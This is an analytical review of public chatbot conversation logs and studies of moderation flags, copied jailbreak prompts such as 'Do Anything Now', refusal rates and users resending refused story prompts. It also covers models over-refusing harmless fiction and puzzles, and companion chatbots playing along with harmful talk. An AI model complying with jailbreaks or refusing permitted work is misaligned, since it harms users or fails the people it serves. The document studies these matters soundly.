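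*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a free website that required no registration. They came from 210,479 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or put a question to two anonymous models side by side. The team published rankings of the models to keep people coming back.

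The site offered 25 models, but almost half of the conversations (490,712) were with the default, Vicuna-13B, a small open model without safety training. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4. The collection therefore mainly shows what people said to a weak, compliant chatbot.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. From April 2023 to May 2024, they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About three quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the collection, which has 4.7 million conversations, some with newer models such as GPT-4o. That version runs to July 2025, so the two collections show how people used models from 2023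 to 2025, not the current ones.

The LMSYS site obtained consent through its terms of use. WildChat showed visitors an agreement about collecting and publishing their data, then a pop-up asking them to confirm that they accepted publication. Neither site required an account, so the IP address is the closest thing to a user's identity in either collection. WildChat's public files contain a hash, or scrambled version, of the IP address, along with the user's country, state and some browser details.

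Neither group of users resembles the general public. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. People comparing two chatbots have a good reason to ask for something forbidden, since chatbots differ in what they refuse. WildChat's users more often had a task to do, and in a sample of 1,000 conversations 62% were requests for help with writing. But Zhao and colleagues think many worked in IT, and others came from Reddit forums where people had posted the link. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration.

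Some of the traffic may not have come from people typing. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that a script had probably submitted in bulk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in WildChat's later traffic. It removed 3,099 hashed addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each. A few such sources can easily distort a percentage based on a million conversations.

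### What the classifiers flagged

Both teams ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on every message. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it, from the user or the model. By this rule, 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%, were unsafe. Zhao and colleagues counted single messages instead and added a second classifier, Detoxify. They found that 10.46% of users' messages were flagged by at least one of the two classifiers.

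These figures use different units and classifiers, so they don't show that WildChat's users behaved twice as badly. A fairer comparison uses OpenAI's classifier alone on users' messages. The classifier flagged 6.05% of these messages in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The ratio is still about two to one, although the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations.

The categories also differ, with the same warning about units. A conversation or message can fall into several.

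| Category | LMSYS-Chat-1M, share of conversations | WildChat, share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 3.4% | 5.93% |
| Harassment | 2.1% | 0.70% |
| Violence | 0.9% | 0.79% |
| Hate | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Sexual content dominates the flagged material in both logs. Zhao and colleagues say that it made up 88.5% of the user messages OpenAI's classifier flagged, and the breakdown in their appendix implies an even higher share. Harassment was much more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it appeared in 39% of the flagged conversations. People who came to test models may have tried more insults, but the LMSYS count also includes the models' replies.

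These five categories match boundary testing poorly. None of them covers drugs, fraud or hacking, so a politely worded request for a methamphetamine recipe could pass unflagged. The classifier might also flag a novelist's murder scene for violence. The 5.4% and 10.46% figures are therefore not estimates of how often people test boundaries.

The classifiers also missed many messages that fell within their own categories. OpenAI's classifier and Detoxify both flagged only 3.73% of WildChat's user messages. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one of the two had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that each classifier was missing real cases. Zheng and colleagues found harmful messages that OpenAI's classifier had not flagged, including one about how to kill a neighbour and get away with it. They built a deliberately hard test from such misses, and the next version of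 the classifier scored 0.36 out of 1 on it.

### Attempts, successes and copied prompts

Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak "attempt" if a classifier flags a user message, and as a "success" if it also flags the model's reply. Someone who openly asked for an erotic story and got one counts as a successful jailbreaker, even if there was no safeguard to bypass. By this measure, 85% of the 15,925 attempts on Vicuna-13B succeeded, compared with 6% of the 831 on Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training.

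The share of attempts also varied greatly between models. It was 3.2% for Vicuna-13B but 22.8% for the larger Vicuna-33B, and nearly all of the larger model's flagged replies were sexual. Since the team did not remove duplicates, a few very active users or a script could have caused much of the difference. Users may also have learned which model would write what they wanted.

WildChat shows the use of copied jailbreaks more clearly. Zhao and colleagues searched it for the seven most common jailbreak prompts that also circulated online and found 9,845 uses, about 0.4% of all user messages. The "Do Anything Now" prompt came from the most addresses, 531, which used it about four times each on average. A prompt written to produce erotic stories had the most uses, 3,903, but these came from only 211 addresses, or about 18 uses each on average.

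Someone who only wants to know whether a prompt works can find out in one or two tries, so the people who pasted the erotic prompt again and again probably wanted the stories. This suggests that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were not boundary tests in the hobbyists' sense. The evidence about motive is indirect, though, and a handful of people who used the prompt hundreds of times could have raised the average.

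### What the filtered release leaves out

Many researchers never see the flagged part of WildChat, because the standard public version of the larger collection excludes toxic conversations. That version has about 3.2 million conversations, counting those that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed, and the full version has 4.7 million. If toxicity is the only reason for the difference, the filter removes about a third of the collection. This share is far higher than the 10.46% of messages flagged in the original paper, perhaps because one toxic message can exclude a long conversation or because the later traffic was different.

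Deshmukh and colleagues found many explicit prompts among the conversations that the filter had labelled non-toxic. A researcher who counts harmful requests in the standard version is therefore counting the ones that the filter missed.

Some studies filter the logs further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which looks for problems that users do not complain about, started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat. It dropped those with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial or explicit, then sampled 100,000 of the rest. This filtering suits the study's purpose but makes the sample useless for measuring refusals.

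### How often do chatbots refuse?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined whether refusals explained why users complained about replies. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 exchanges where the user reacted positively, 1,000 where the user reacted negatively and 1,000 chosen at random. They then grouped replies with similar meanings and looked for the group that contained refusals.

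About 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies were refusals. Refusals were about as common among replies that users liked as among those they disliked, so most complaints were about ordinary bad answers. However, WildChat had too few refusals to compare the two groups precisely, and clustering may have missed refusals that were hedged or unusually worded.

Refusals did matter to some users. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read examples and found people praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some of this praise was part of a jailbreak, meant to encourage the model to continue. Training a chatbot to repeat whatever users praised would risk teaching it to comply with harmful requests.

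Those replies came from old models. More recently, Reflection ran 100,000 WildChat prompts through 13 open models, including its own new model, Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The prompts were deduplicated and came from English conversations in which the user sent only one message. Another model judged the replies. The models refused between 1.7% (two DeepSeek models) and 4.3% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the prompts, and Beam refused 2.3%. They "pivoted" on a further 0.5% to 1.3%, helping with something other than what the user had asked for.

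This range looks higher than Liu and colleagues' WildChat figure, but that does not prove chatbots have become stricter. Liu and colleagues looked at exchanges from anywhere in a conversation, while Reflection used only conversations with a single message, some of which may have ended there because the user left after a refusal. The two studies also identified refusals differently. Reflection counted replies that gave only part of what the user wanted as answers, not refusals.

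### Why the rate depends on what is counted

A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by a total, and it can vary widely depending on which requests make up that total. Reflection also gave Beam a human-written safety test, about half of which consisted of adversarial conversations. Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of the harmful requests in that test. It complied with 81.5% of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so it failed to help with up to 18.5% of them. Beam refused or pivoted on 3.4% of the WildChat prompts.

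All three figures can be right because almost everything in the WildChat sample was harmless and on some other subject. If *h* is the share of harmful requests, the overall rate is

R = h × (rate on harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (rate on harmless requests)

An overall refusal rate can't show whether a chatbot refuses the right requests, because the same rate can include many over-refusals or none. Suppose that Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9% of the harmful requests in WildChat too. If 1% of the prompts were harmful, they would account for 0.9 percentage points of Beam's overall rate of 3.4%. The other 2.5 points would come from harmless prompts, so most of Beam's refusals would be over-refusals. If 3.8% were harmful, they would account for the whole 3.4%, and Beam would have refused no harmless prompts.

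Reflection argues that because Beam's rate is similar to other models', its over-refusal on sensitive subjects does not extend to ordinary requests. That is reasonable for WildChat as a whole, but less reassuring for a nurse or a crime writer, whose requests may all be on sensitive subjects.

Many people can also encounter refusals even if a chatbot rarely refuses. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 42% of regular users remembered at least one refusal. If a chatbot refused 1% of messages at random, a user would have a 42% chance of at least one refusal after 54 messages (1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42). Real refusals concentrate on certain subjects and therefore on certain people, but the survey and the logs do not contradict each other.

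### Pupils with a classroom chatbot

Classroom logs differ from the others because the users had not gone looking for a chatbot to test. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), a paper by staff at the Singapore government's technology agency, examines two sets of anonymous classroom messages. One has 282 prompts from a single science class, and the other has 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used. The paper calls the pupils middle-school students, but the two teachers interviewed for it worked in primary schools, so the pupils' exact ages are unclear.

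Many of the questions were about sex. Some were innocent, such as what sex is or how to kiss. Others were explicit, and the chatbot answered some of those. Pupils also asked about stabbing other students, picking a teacher's pocket and building a bomb. They swore at the chatbot and tried racist slurs on it.

When pupils asked about something illegal, they typically asked how to do it *legally*. Khoo and colleagues conclude that the pupils knew the acts were against the law and wanted help getting round it. This is possible, but nobody asked the pupils why they worded their questions this way. Some may have heard that chatbots refuse illegal requests and added "legally" in the hope of an answer. Others may have found the question funny.

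The teachers' accounts offer some evidence about motive. One said that pupils were curious and felt safe asking a chatbot things they would not ask an adult. The same teacher noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates would alert the teacher. This fits Suler's idea that people hold back less when nobody can see them. But pupils who share a chatbot may also each type less, which could explain some of the difference.

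The other teacher observed that pranksters soon got bored, so the paper suggests that strict filtering might discourage them. Zo's angriest users reacted to blocking in the opposite way. Both observations could hold if the pupils wanted a funny reply and Zo's users wanted to vent, although one teacher's impression is weak evidence. Larger logs are needed to show whether refusals make people leave.

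Khoo and colleagues do not say what share of the prompts was inappropriate, so the logs show that pupils ask such questions but not how often. Not every worrying message was a test. One pupil asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A classifier might group that message with the bomb questions, but a researcher who did so would badly misunderstand it.

The paper's benchmark, a set of 299 test prompts based partly on these logs, shows that the right response also depends on who is asking. In the benchmark, a children's teaching assistant should refuse a question about how to kiss someone. If an adult asked an ordinary chatbot the same question, refusing would be an over-refusal. Anonymous logs such as WildChat do not record age, so anyone who labels the refusals in them as right or wrong has to assume the user's age.

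### Companion chatbots in screenshots

*Illusions of Intimacy*, the study in which companion chatbots went along with much of their users' harmful talk, used screenshots of conversations that people had posted online, not a log of everything they typed. The researchers collected 107,033 images posted in Reddit forums about companion chatbots in 2022 and 2023, found 39,554 with screenshots of conversations, and used a model to read the text. Extremely harmful content appeared in 27% of the dialogues, so the study appears to describe much worse behaviour than the research logs do.

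People rarely post dull chats, while a shocking or absurd reply may earn jokes and approval. The study found that forum members often treated harmful replies as entertainment. *Illusions of Intimacy* acknowledges that its dialogues overrepresent extreme and boundary-pushing exchanges. The 27% therefore describes what people thought worth sharing, and the low share of refusals may partly reflect that polite refusals are less entertaining.

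The finding that users usually started the harmful exchange depends on the turn and the type of harm. The researchers recorded the turn at which each side's language first crossed a threshold for harm. In the first turn, users crossed it more often than chatbots in every category, for example by 674 to 383 for sexual content. From the second turn on, chatbots led in sexual content, violence and harassment. Over the four turns for which the paper gives counts, chatbots crossed the threshold more often than users for violence (1,909 to 1,476) and harassment (2,339 to 1,947), and about as often for sexual content.

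The first turn in a screenshot may not be the start of the conversation. The typical screenshot shows only five turns, and the person who posted it chose where to begin. A user's violent first line could be a reply to an earlier chatbot message that the screenshot leaves out.

The claim that chatbots played along is somewhat stronger, because it concerns replies to visible messages. But another model sorted the replies, and it matched human judgement in only 61% of the cases the researchers checked. Companion chatbots probably played along often, at least in the exchanges that forum users chose to post, but the study's exact percentages deserve little trust.

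### What the logs cannot show

Logs do not record motive, and repeated use of the same prompt is at best a clue to it. Inferring intent from a flagged message is especially risky because the classifier flags messages based on their subject and wording.

The logs also don't reliably identify individual users. A family or an office can share one IP address, and one person can appear under several by switching networks or using a VPN, a service that hides the user's real address. Deshmukh and colleagues found almost identical story prompts under different hashed addresses. They concluded that the simplest explanation was often one person on several connections, and merged those addresses. The 211 "users" of the erotic jailbreak may therefore be fewer than 211 people. Retries are also hard to trace, since someone may try again after a refusal in a new conversation and from a new address.

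The largest gap in the public logs is the people who never used the sites that collected them. People who subscribed to a commercial chatbot had little reason to use a free research site, and people who valued privacy had good reason to avoid one that announced it would publish what they typed. Someone planning a serious crime might well have stayed away for the same reason. People who wanted sexual content without linking it to an account had a reason to use these sites. The logs therefore probably overstate the share of chatbot use that is sexual and may understate how often people ask for help with crimes they intend to commit. Nobody can correct for either bias without comparable data from the chatbot companies.

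### Consent and privacy

People who test a chatbot's limits often type things that would look terrible if linked to their names. WildChat's two consent screens protect users better than the LMSYS site's terms of use, which many visitors probably accepted without reading. But someone can still click "OK" at the start and forget, an hour into a conversation, that it may be published.

Consent also covers only the person typing. One pupil in the MinorBench logs asked for a sexual story about someone, presumably a classmate, who had not consented. The pupils themselves were using a chatbot in class, which is very different from an adult choosing to visit a research site. The Reddit users in *Illusions of Intimacy* had posted their screenshots publicly to amuse other fans, not for researchers to analyse. The study removed usernames and reported its results in aggregate.

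Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal details. Zhao and colleagues used software to delete names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. Such software misses some details, and a story about someone's job and town can identify them even without their name.

WildChat's hashed addresses create a further risk. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual, but they acknowledge that researchers could link conversations from the same user. Linking makes the data far more useful, because a single message reveals so little about motive. But a name mentioned in one conversation could then identify who wrote all the others under that address.

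Public search tools make this easier. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for searching both collections and examining particular users' conversation patterns. The paper mentions research on chatbot misuse as one of the tool's purposes. The tool can help researchers understand people who test a chatbot's limits, but it could also help someone embarrass them. In July and August 2024, people at 962 IP addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times.

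Researchers can reduce the harm without giving up the data. Deshmukh and colleagues paraphrase users' prompts instead of quoting them, so that a reader cannot simply search for the original. The maintainers of *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 publicly shared conversations, approve each request for access by hand. Anyone given access must promise not to identify anyone and to delete conversations on request, though these rules only work if people keep their promises.

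The dangerous content needs similar care. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations in their release so that others could study them. Zhao and colleagues printed one jailbreak prompt in full but will share the rest only with people who explain why they need them for safety research. This limits copying, though most of these prompts were already online. Withholding the conversations themselves would be worse, because outsiders would have to rely on the companies to tell them what people ask for and how often chatbots refuse.

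## Story writers on WildChat: what users do around a refusal

Retries are hard to trace in public logs, but Deshmukh and colleagues found a way to follow many of them in requests for stories. Their study is mainly about how people revise prompts for fiction and discusses refusals in only one paragraph, but that paragraph gives unusually direct evidence of what people do after a chatbot refuses a request.

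### Linking prompts into trees

Deshmukh and colleagues kept the 2,560,447 English prompts of at least 20 words from the later version of WildChat. A language model classified 275,635 of these (10.8%) as requests for stories. People checked a sample of 100 prompts and found that the model had missed no story requests, but 22% of the prompts it had picked were something else.

The researchers then looked for prompts that were nearly the same. They took the first 300 tokens of each prompt, listed every run of three consecutive tokens, and calculated how much two prompts' lists overlapped:

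J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of runs in the two prompts. The formula divides the number of runs that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. If two prompts have 100 runs each and share 70, the score is 70/130, or 0.54. Pairs of prompts that scored at least 0.5 went into the same group.

They arranged each group as a tree of edits, with the earliest prompt as the root and each later prompt attached to its parent, the earlier prompt it most resembles. Someone who returns to an old version of a story and takes it in a new direction starts a new branch. There were 24,291 trees with at least two prompts. The median tree had three prompts and the largest had 1,811.

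For 94.2% of the prompts that had a parent, the parent was in a different conversation, so a researcher who studied one conversation at a time would have missed almost all of these links. But the method compares long prompts that resemble each other, so it misses a user who stays in the conversation and types "please just write it". Studies of single conversations can catch that kind of retry, but neither approach gives a complete count.

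The researchers merged addresses that sent near-identical prompts, so two strangers who copied the same prompt from a forum could count as one user trying twice.

### Which stories the models refused

Another model labelled 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of all the English prompts. "Explicit" here covers sexual and fetish content and crude humour about bodies. In a hand-checked sample, 90% of the prompts labelled explicit were labelled correctly.

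The 43.5% is a share of prompts, not people, and a few people wrote a great many prompts. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) estimated that 2% of users who asked for fiction in the first release of WildChat produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all English conversations, but only 7.1% when they counted one conversation per user.

The models refused about 23% of the explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. The overall rate for stories would then be

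0.435 × 23% + 0.565 × 1.9% ≈ 11.1%

That is more than ten times the rate Liu and colleagues found in WildChat as a whole, which was under 1%. About 90% of the refusals would have been responses to explicit prompts, so the study is mostly about people who wanted sexual or crude entertainment. Someone who asks for bomb instructions may react to a refusal differently.

### Sending the same prompt again

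On sensitive subjects, 17% of prompts that followed a refusal repeated text the same user had sent within the previous two hours, compared with 8% of prompts that followed an answer. Deshmukh and colleagues compared each user's behavior after refusals with the same user's behavior after answers and balanced the trees, so a few huge trees cannot explain the gap.

The 17% is a share of the prompts that followed a refusal. It leaves out users who gave up, so the share of all refusals that led to a resend must be lower. The other 83% of those prompts had different wording, but the paper does not report how many toned the request down and how many simply continued the story.

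For the average user, about 36% of the resends after a refusal got an answer. That figure would have been zero if the models had always made the same decision about the same text, and about 77% if every explicit prompt had faced the same independent 23% chance of refusal each time. The actual figure is between the two, which suggests that the wording strongly affected the outcome but did not fully determine it. This comparison is rough, because "sensitive" and "explicit" may not cover the same prompts and some users may have switched models between attempts.

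Story prompts may be especially prone to such inconsistency. In Larsen's tests of repeated prompts, decisions were less consistent for prompts with several sentences than for prompts with one, although the correlation was weak (−0.21). The median story prompt on WildChat was 114 words long. Larsen also found that decisions varied more on prompts that a model was more willing to answer, and companies allow some kinds of explicit fiction and prohibit others.

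Refusals were also more consistent within a conversation than between conversations. Within a conversation, the model processed its earlier refusal before replying again. In a new conversation, these chatbots had no record of that refusal. A refusal on WildChat therefore applied to one message and put no lasting limit on the user.

A refusal rate therefore doesn't show how many users eventually got what they asked for. If a model refuses a prompt and then answers the same prompt an hour later, a count of messages gives a refusal rate of 50%, even though the user got the story. A company that wanted consistent refusals would have to test the same prompt repeatedly in separate conversations, as Larsen did.

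### Does a refusal make the story more attractive?

Psychological reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody has threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance predicts that banning something makes it more attractive. *Counterfinality* gives an example from Florida, where Dade County banned products containing phosphates in 1972. Some residents smuggled in phosphate detergent from neighbouring counties. In a 1975 study, residents of Miami, where the ban applied, rated the detergent better at cleaning clothes than residents of Tampa did.

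If refusals had this effect, users would want a story more after a chatbot refused to write it. The extra resends fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that users who were refused still want a story, while many who got an answer are satisfied. A better test would compare refusals with answers that users disliked, because both are disappointing but only a refusal takes away a freedom.

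People can also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with harm, as participants did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Those with a stronger need for definite answers gave lower ratings to the systems that refused. Perhaps people on WildChat sent their prompts again because they disliked being left without a story, whatever the reason for the refusal.

The timing of jailbreaks is harder to explain by reactance. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83.1% of trees containing a jailbreak prompt, the first one was at the root, before any refusal in that tree. They conclude that users typically plan jailbreaks from the start. According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, people experience reactance when they lose a freedom they believed they had. Someone who opens with a jailbreak probably already expects a refusal, so they have less freedom to lose.

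However, the method may exaggerate how often jailbreaks come first. The researchers grouped prompts by their first 300 tokens, and users often put a long jailbreak passage before a request. If a user added such a passage to the same story after a refusal, the new prompt could look different enough to become the root of another tree. Users may also have met refusals on other subjects, or on ChatGPT's own website, and learned to prepare for them.

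The size of the trees is probably the best evidence against reactance as the main explanation. Among users who wrote both kinds of story, explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as the others, counting only trees with at least five prompts. When the comparison was limited to trees without refusals, explicit trees were still 1.54 times as large, so people kept returning to these stories even when no chatbot had refused them.

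The 1.54 may even be too low, because leaving out trees with refusals removes long explicit trees most often. If each explicit prompt had an independent 23% chance of refusal, a tree of ten would have only a 7% chance of containing no refusals (0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). For a tree of ten other prompts, the chance would be 83% (0.981¹⁰ ≈ 0.83). Refusals actually cluster on particular prompts, so the bias is smaller than this, but it works in the same direction.

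A general ban on sexual content could still have attracted some users even when ChatGPT didn't refuse their requests. Many probably knew about the ban and may have found such stories more exciting because of it. The logs cannot rule this out, since nobody knows how much the same people would have wanted the stories if ChatGPT had allowed them.

Some users may resend a prompt after a refusal out of habit, as they would after any other reply they didn't like. Gupta and colleagues found that the average fiction user with at least two conversations repeated or nearly repeated an earlier opening prompt about 42% of the time, compared with 85% for the ten most active users. They compare some of this to "re-rolling", when a player restarts a game until it begins the way they want. One user kept starting conversations with the same prompt until they apparently got a reply they liked, then built on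 it by copying part of it into the next prompt.

Other users may have sent a prompt again because they had learned from experience that the chatbot was inconsistent and that trying again sometimes worked. They need not have been angry or wanted the story more.

Psychologists usually measure reactance by asking people about it. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used an 11-item questionnaire with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". WildChat has no comparable measure. Researchers could test for reactance by refusing the same harmless story to a random half of participants, giving the other half a dull version, and asking everyone how much they still wanted a good one. Until someone runs such a test, reactance is a possible contributor to the resends, but the data can be explained without it.

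### Fiction as a motive and as a cover story

Many WildChat users wanted fiction for its own sake. Gupta and colleagues describe one who started nearly the same scene, about a video-game character going into labour, thousands of times over several months. Another returned to a time-travel story in more than 30 conversations, changing small details such as whether a scarf was magical. Many of these users seem to enjoy getting a slightly different story each time, although the researchers say they would have to talk to users to be sure.

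People can also use fiction to disguise a harmful request. Someone who wants to commit fraud could ask for a scene in which one character teaches another how to do it. The story is a pretext if the person wants to use part of it in real life, and a plain list of steps would serve them just as well. A novelist who asks for the same scene needs convincing characters and may not care whether the method works.

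This distinction doesn't help much with most of the refusals in the study. When someone asks for an erotic story, the content the chatbot might refuse is the story itself, so the fiction isn't a cover for some other request. Safe completion is also less useful here than for a bomb scene, because the user may not want an erotic story with the erotic part left out.

A user's tree of edits gives some evidence of motive that a single prompt does not. Of the edits that Deshmukh and colleagues classified, about 40% concerned the plot and another 14% concerned how characters looked or behaved. A person who only wanted a drug recipe would have little reason to give a chemist character red hair or rewrite the ending. If the user kept asking for exact quantities while leaving the characters the same, the story would more likely be a pretext.

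Even this evidence is limited, because some novelists care a great deal about technical accuracy and a patient criminal could edit the characters too. The median address in the collection sent only two story prompts, which is very little to judge a person by, and a chatbot answering the first prompt has no edits to consider.

A prompt can also be both role-play and a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character who has no restrictions. Deshmukh and colleagues counted a prompt as a jailbreak only if it was an attempt to override the model's limits, so sexual content alone did not qualify. By that definition, about 7% of the edits started from a prompt that contained a jailbreak. Most of the revising was ordinary work on a story, even though many of the stories were explicit.

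### Refusals of harmless creative work

A company that treated fiction as a likely pretext would block many people who really were writing fiction. Current models already refuse some harmless fiction prompts. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on the design of interactive stories, in which the audience's choices affect what happens. OpenAI's image model, GPT image 2, refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts, two for puzzles, one for a set of rules and one for a plot, because its safety filter had classed them as prohibited cyber content. Repeated attempts got the same result.

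The benchmark's 15 original tasks include 44 prompts for text or code. If Fable 5 was given all 44, it refused 9% of them. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used as a judge, also twice refused to rate a puzzle that another model had written.

Other refusals were less firm. Some models complied when the researchers repeated a request, and others when told that the content was fictitious. A writer can say that truthfully, but someone else can say it to hide their purpose, so it is weak evidence of who is asking. In these cases the first refusal made extra work for honest users and would probably not have stopped a dishonest one.

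Eisner (2026), in *EnigmaForge*, found much higher rates with puzzles hidden in invented documents such as letters, receipts and ships' logbooks. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 176. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered all 600. Fable 5.1 did very well on the 14 puzzles it answered, so the filter was blocking work the model could do.

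The 97.5% block rate for Fable 5.1 is not an estimate of how often it refuses creative work, because one program generated all 600 puzzles. They are so similar that a single mistaken pattern in the filter could have blocked nearly all of them. Eisner does not identify what triggered the blocks. Format also mattered, since Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted many of those written as prose.

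A mistaken refusal may interrupt a writer's story or lead them to spend an afternoon rewording a harmless puzzle. Gupta and colleagues think restrictions on explicit content also make stories less immersive for some readers. Mistaken refusals may affect later behaviour too. If a chatbot refuses someone's murder mystery and then answers an hour later, that person has good reason to think the next refusal is also a mistake and to send the prompt again.

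## Does a refusal make people leave? A study of 15 models' logs

In *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), Kireyev (2026) tried to measure whether refusals drive people away from 15 models, which the resend figures for WildChat's story writers can't show. Refusal aversion is the tendency of users to disengage after a refusal. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again.

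People who send risky prompts often stop after one message whatever the reply, so simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer would be misleading. In that comparison, users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points.

A company could refuse prompts at random to find out whether refusals make people leave, but it would then have to answer some risky prompts that it would normally refuse. Outside researchers cannot run such a test on a company's chatbot.

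### An experiment nobody ran

Kireyev relies instead on the randomness in chatbots' replies. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, two conversations with the model Vicuna-13b open with the same request for a slightly violent speech of the kind gangsters give their younger brothers. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who wrote again. If chance alone decides who gets the refusal, the difference in users' behavior across many such pairs measures the effect of refusals.

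Kireyev estimated how a refusal in the chatbot's first reply affects whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. Even an empty message counted. He used a language model to label the refusals, and kept only English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation classifier. Ordinary prompts score close to zero, so this cutoff selects prompts with some sign of risk.

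The method estimates the average effect on the refused, which is how much refusals changed the chance that the user sent another message in the conversations where the model refused. In this invented example, 1,000 people send each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Refused | Of these, wrote again | Answered | Of these, wrote again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 360 (40%) | −10 points |
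| An insult for a neighbour | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 90 (15%) | −5 points |
| Both | 500 | 70 (14%) | 1,500 | 450 (30%) | −16 points |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect because most refusals went to people who wanted an insult, and they rarely wrote again anyway. Comparing within each prompt and weighting by the number of refusals gives (100 × −10 + 400 × −5)/500 = −6 points. Weighting by the number of people who sent each prompt would give −7.5 points, the average effect on all users.

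### When the prompts are only similar

Most prompts in a log have no exact match, so Kireyev converts each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and adds the risk score. Models trained on this content and risk data, X, predict the chance that the chatbot refuses the prompt, e(X), and the chance that the user writes again, which is m₀(X) after an answer and m₁(X) after a refusal. Each prediction comes from models trained on other conversations, so they cannot have memorised the result.

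A doubly robust estimator combines the two kinds of prediction and, with enough data, gives the right result if either kind is correct. Let T be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and let Y be 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. The main text of the paper prints this formula for each conversation's contribution:

m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X))

The average of these contributions is the effect on all users, the −7.5 in the example, although Kireyev says the aim is the effect on the refused. To get that, multiply the formula by e(X)/p, where p is the share of conversations with a refusal. This gives more weight to prompts that the chatbot tends to refuse. The first part becomes e(X)(m₁(X) − m₀(X))/p. Replacing e(X) with T there leaves the average unchanged, because e(X) is the average of T for that kind of prompt. The m₁ terms then cancel, leaving

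[T(Y − m₀(X)) − (1 − T)(Y − m₀(X)) × e(X)/(1 − e(X))]/p

A worked example in the paper's appendix uses this second version, and Kireyev reports that it exactly reproduces the published estimate for that model. So the formula in the main text looks like a mistake in the write-up that did not affect the results.

The invented counts show how the second part corrects a bad prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that 30% of people will write again after an answer to either prompt, it predicts that 150 of the 500 refused users would have done so. Only 70 wrote again, a shortfall of 80. Among the answered users, 90 more than predicted wrote again after the speech and 90 fewer after the insult. With weights of 1/9 and 2/3, these errors come to 10 − 60 = −50. So 50 of the shortfall comes from the bad prediction, and the other 30, divided by 500, gives the correct −6 points.

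The appendix gives the example of a real request to a version of GPT-4 Turbo for an episode of *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. Ten conversations opened with this same prompt, and the model refused nine of them. The estimated chance of refusal was 56% for one of the refused conversations and 50% for the answered one. The estimates differ because the models that produced them were trained on different parts of the data, so the adjustment is approximate.

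### How many people stopped writing

Kireyev tested four of the 15 models on two sets of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and log. Thirteen combinations had enough refusals and a narrow enough margin of error to use. The WildChat conversations come either from general traffic or from an extra sample of risky prompts.

Kireyev does not list the baselines in the last column, but they follow from figures in the paper's analysis of labelling errors.

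| Model and log | Effect of a refusal, in points | 95% interval | Would have written again after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | about 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | about 28% |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | about 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | about 31% |
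| GPT-4o, WildChat general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | about 18% |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | about 30% |
| GPT-4o, WildChat risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | about 10% |
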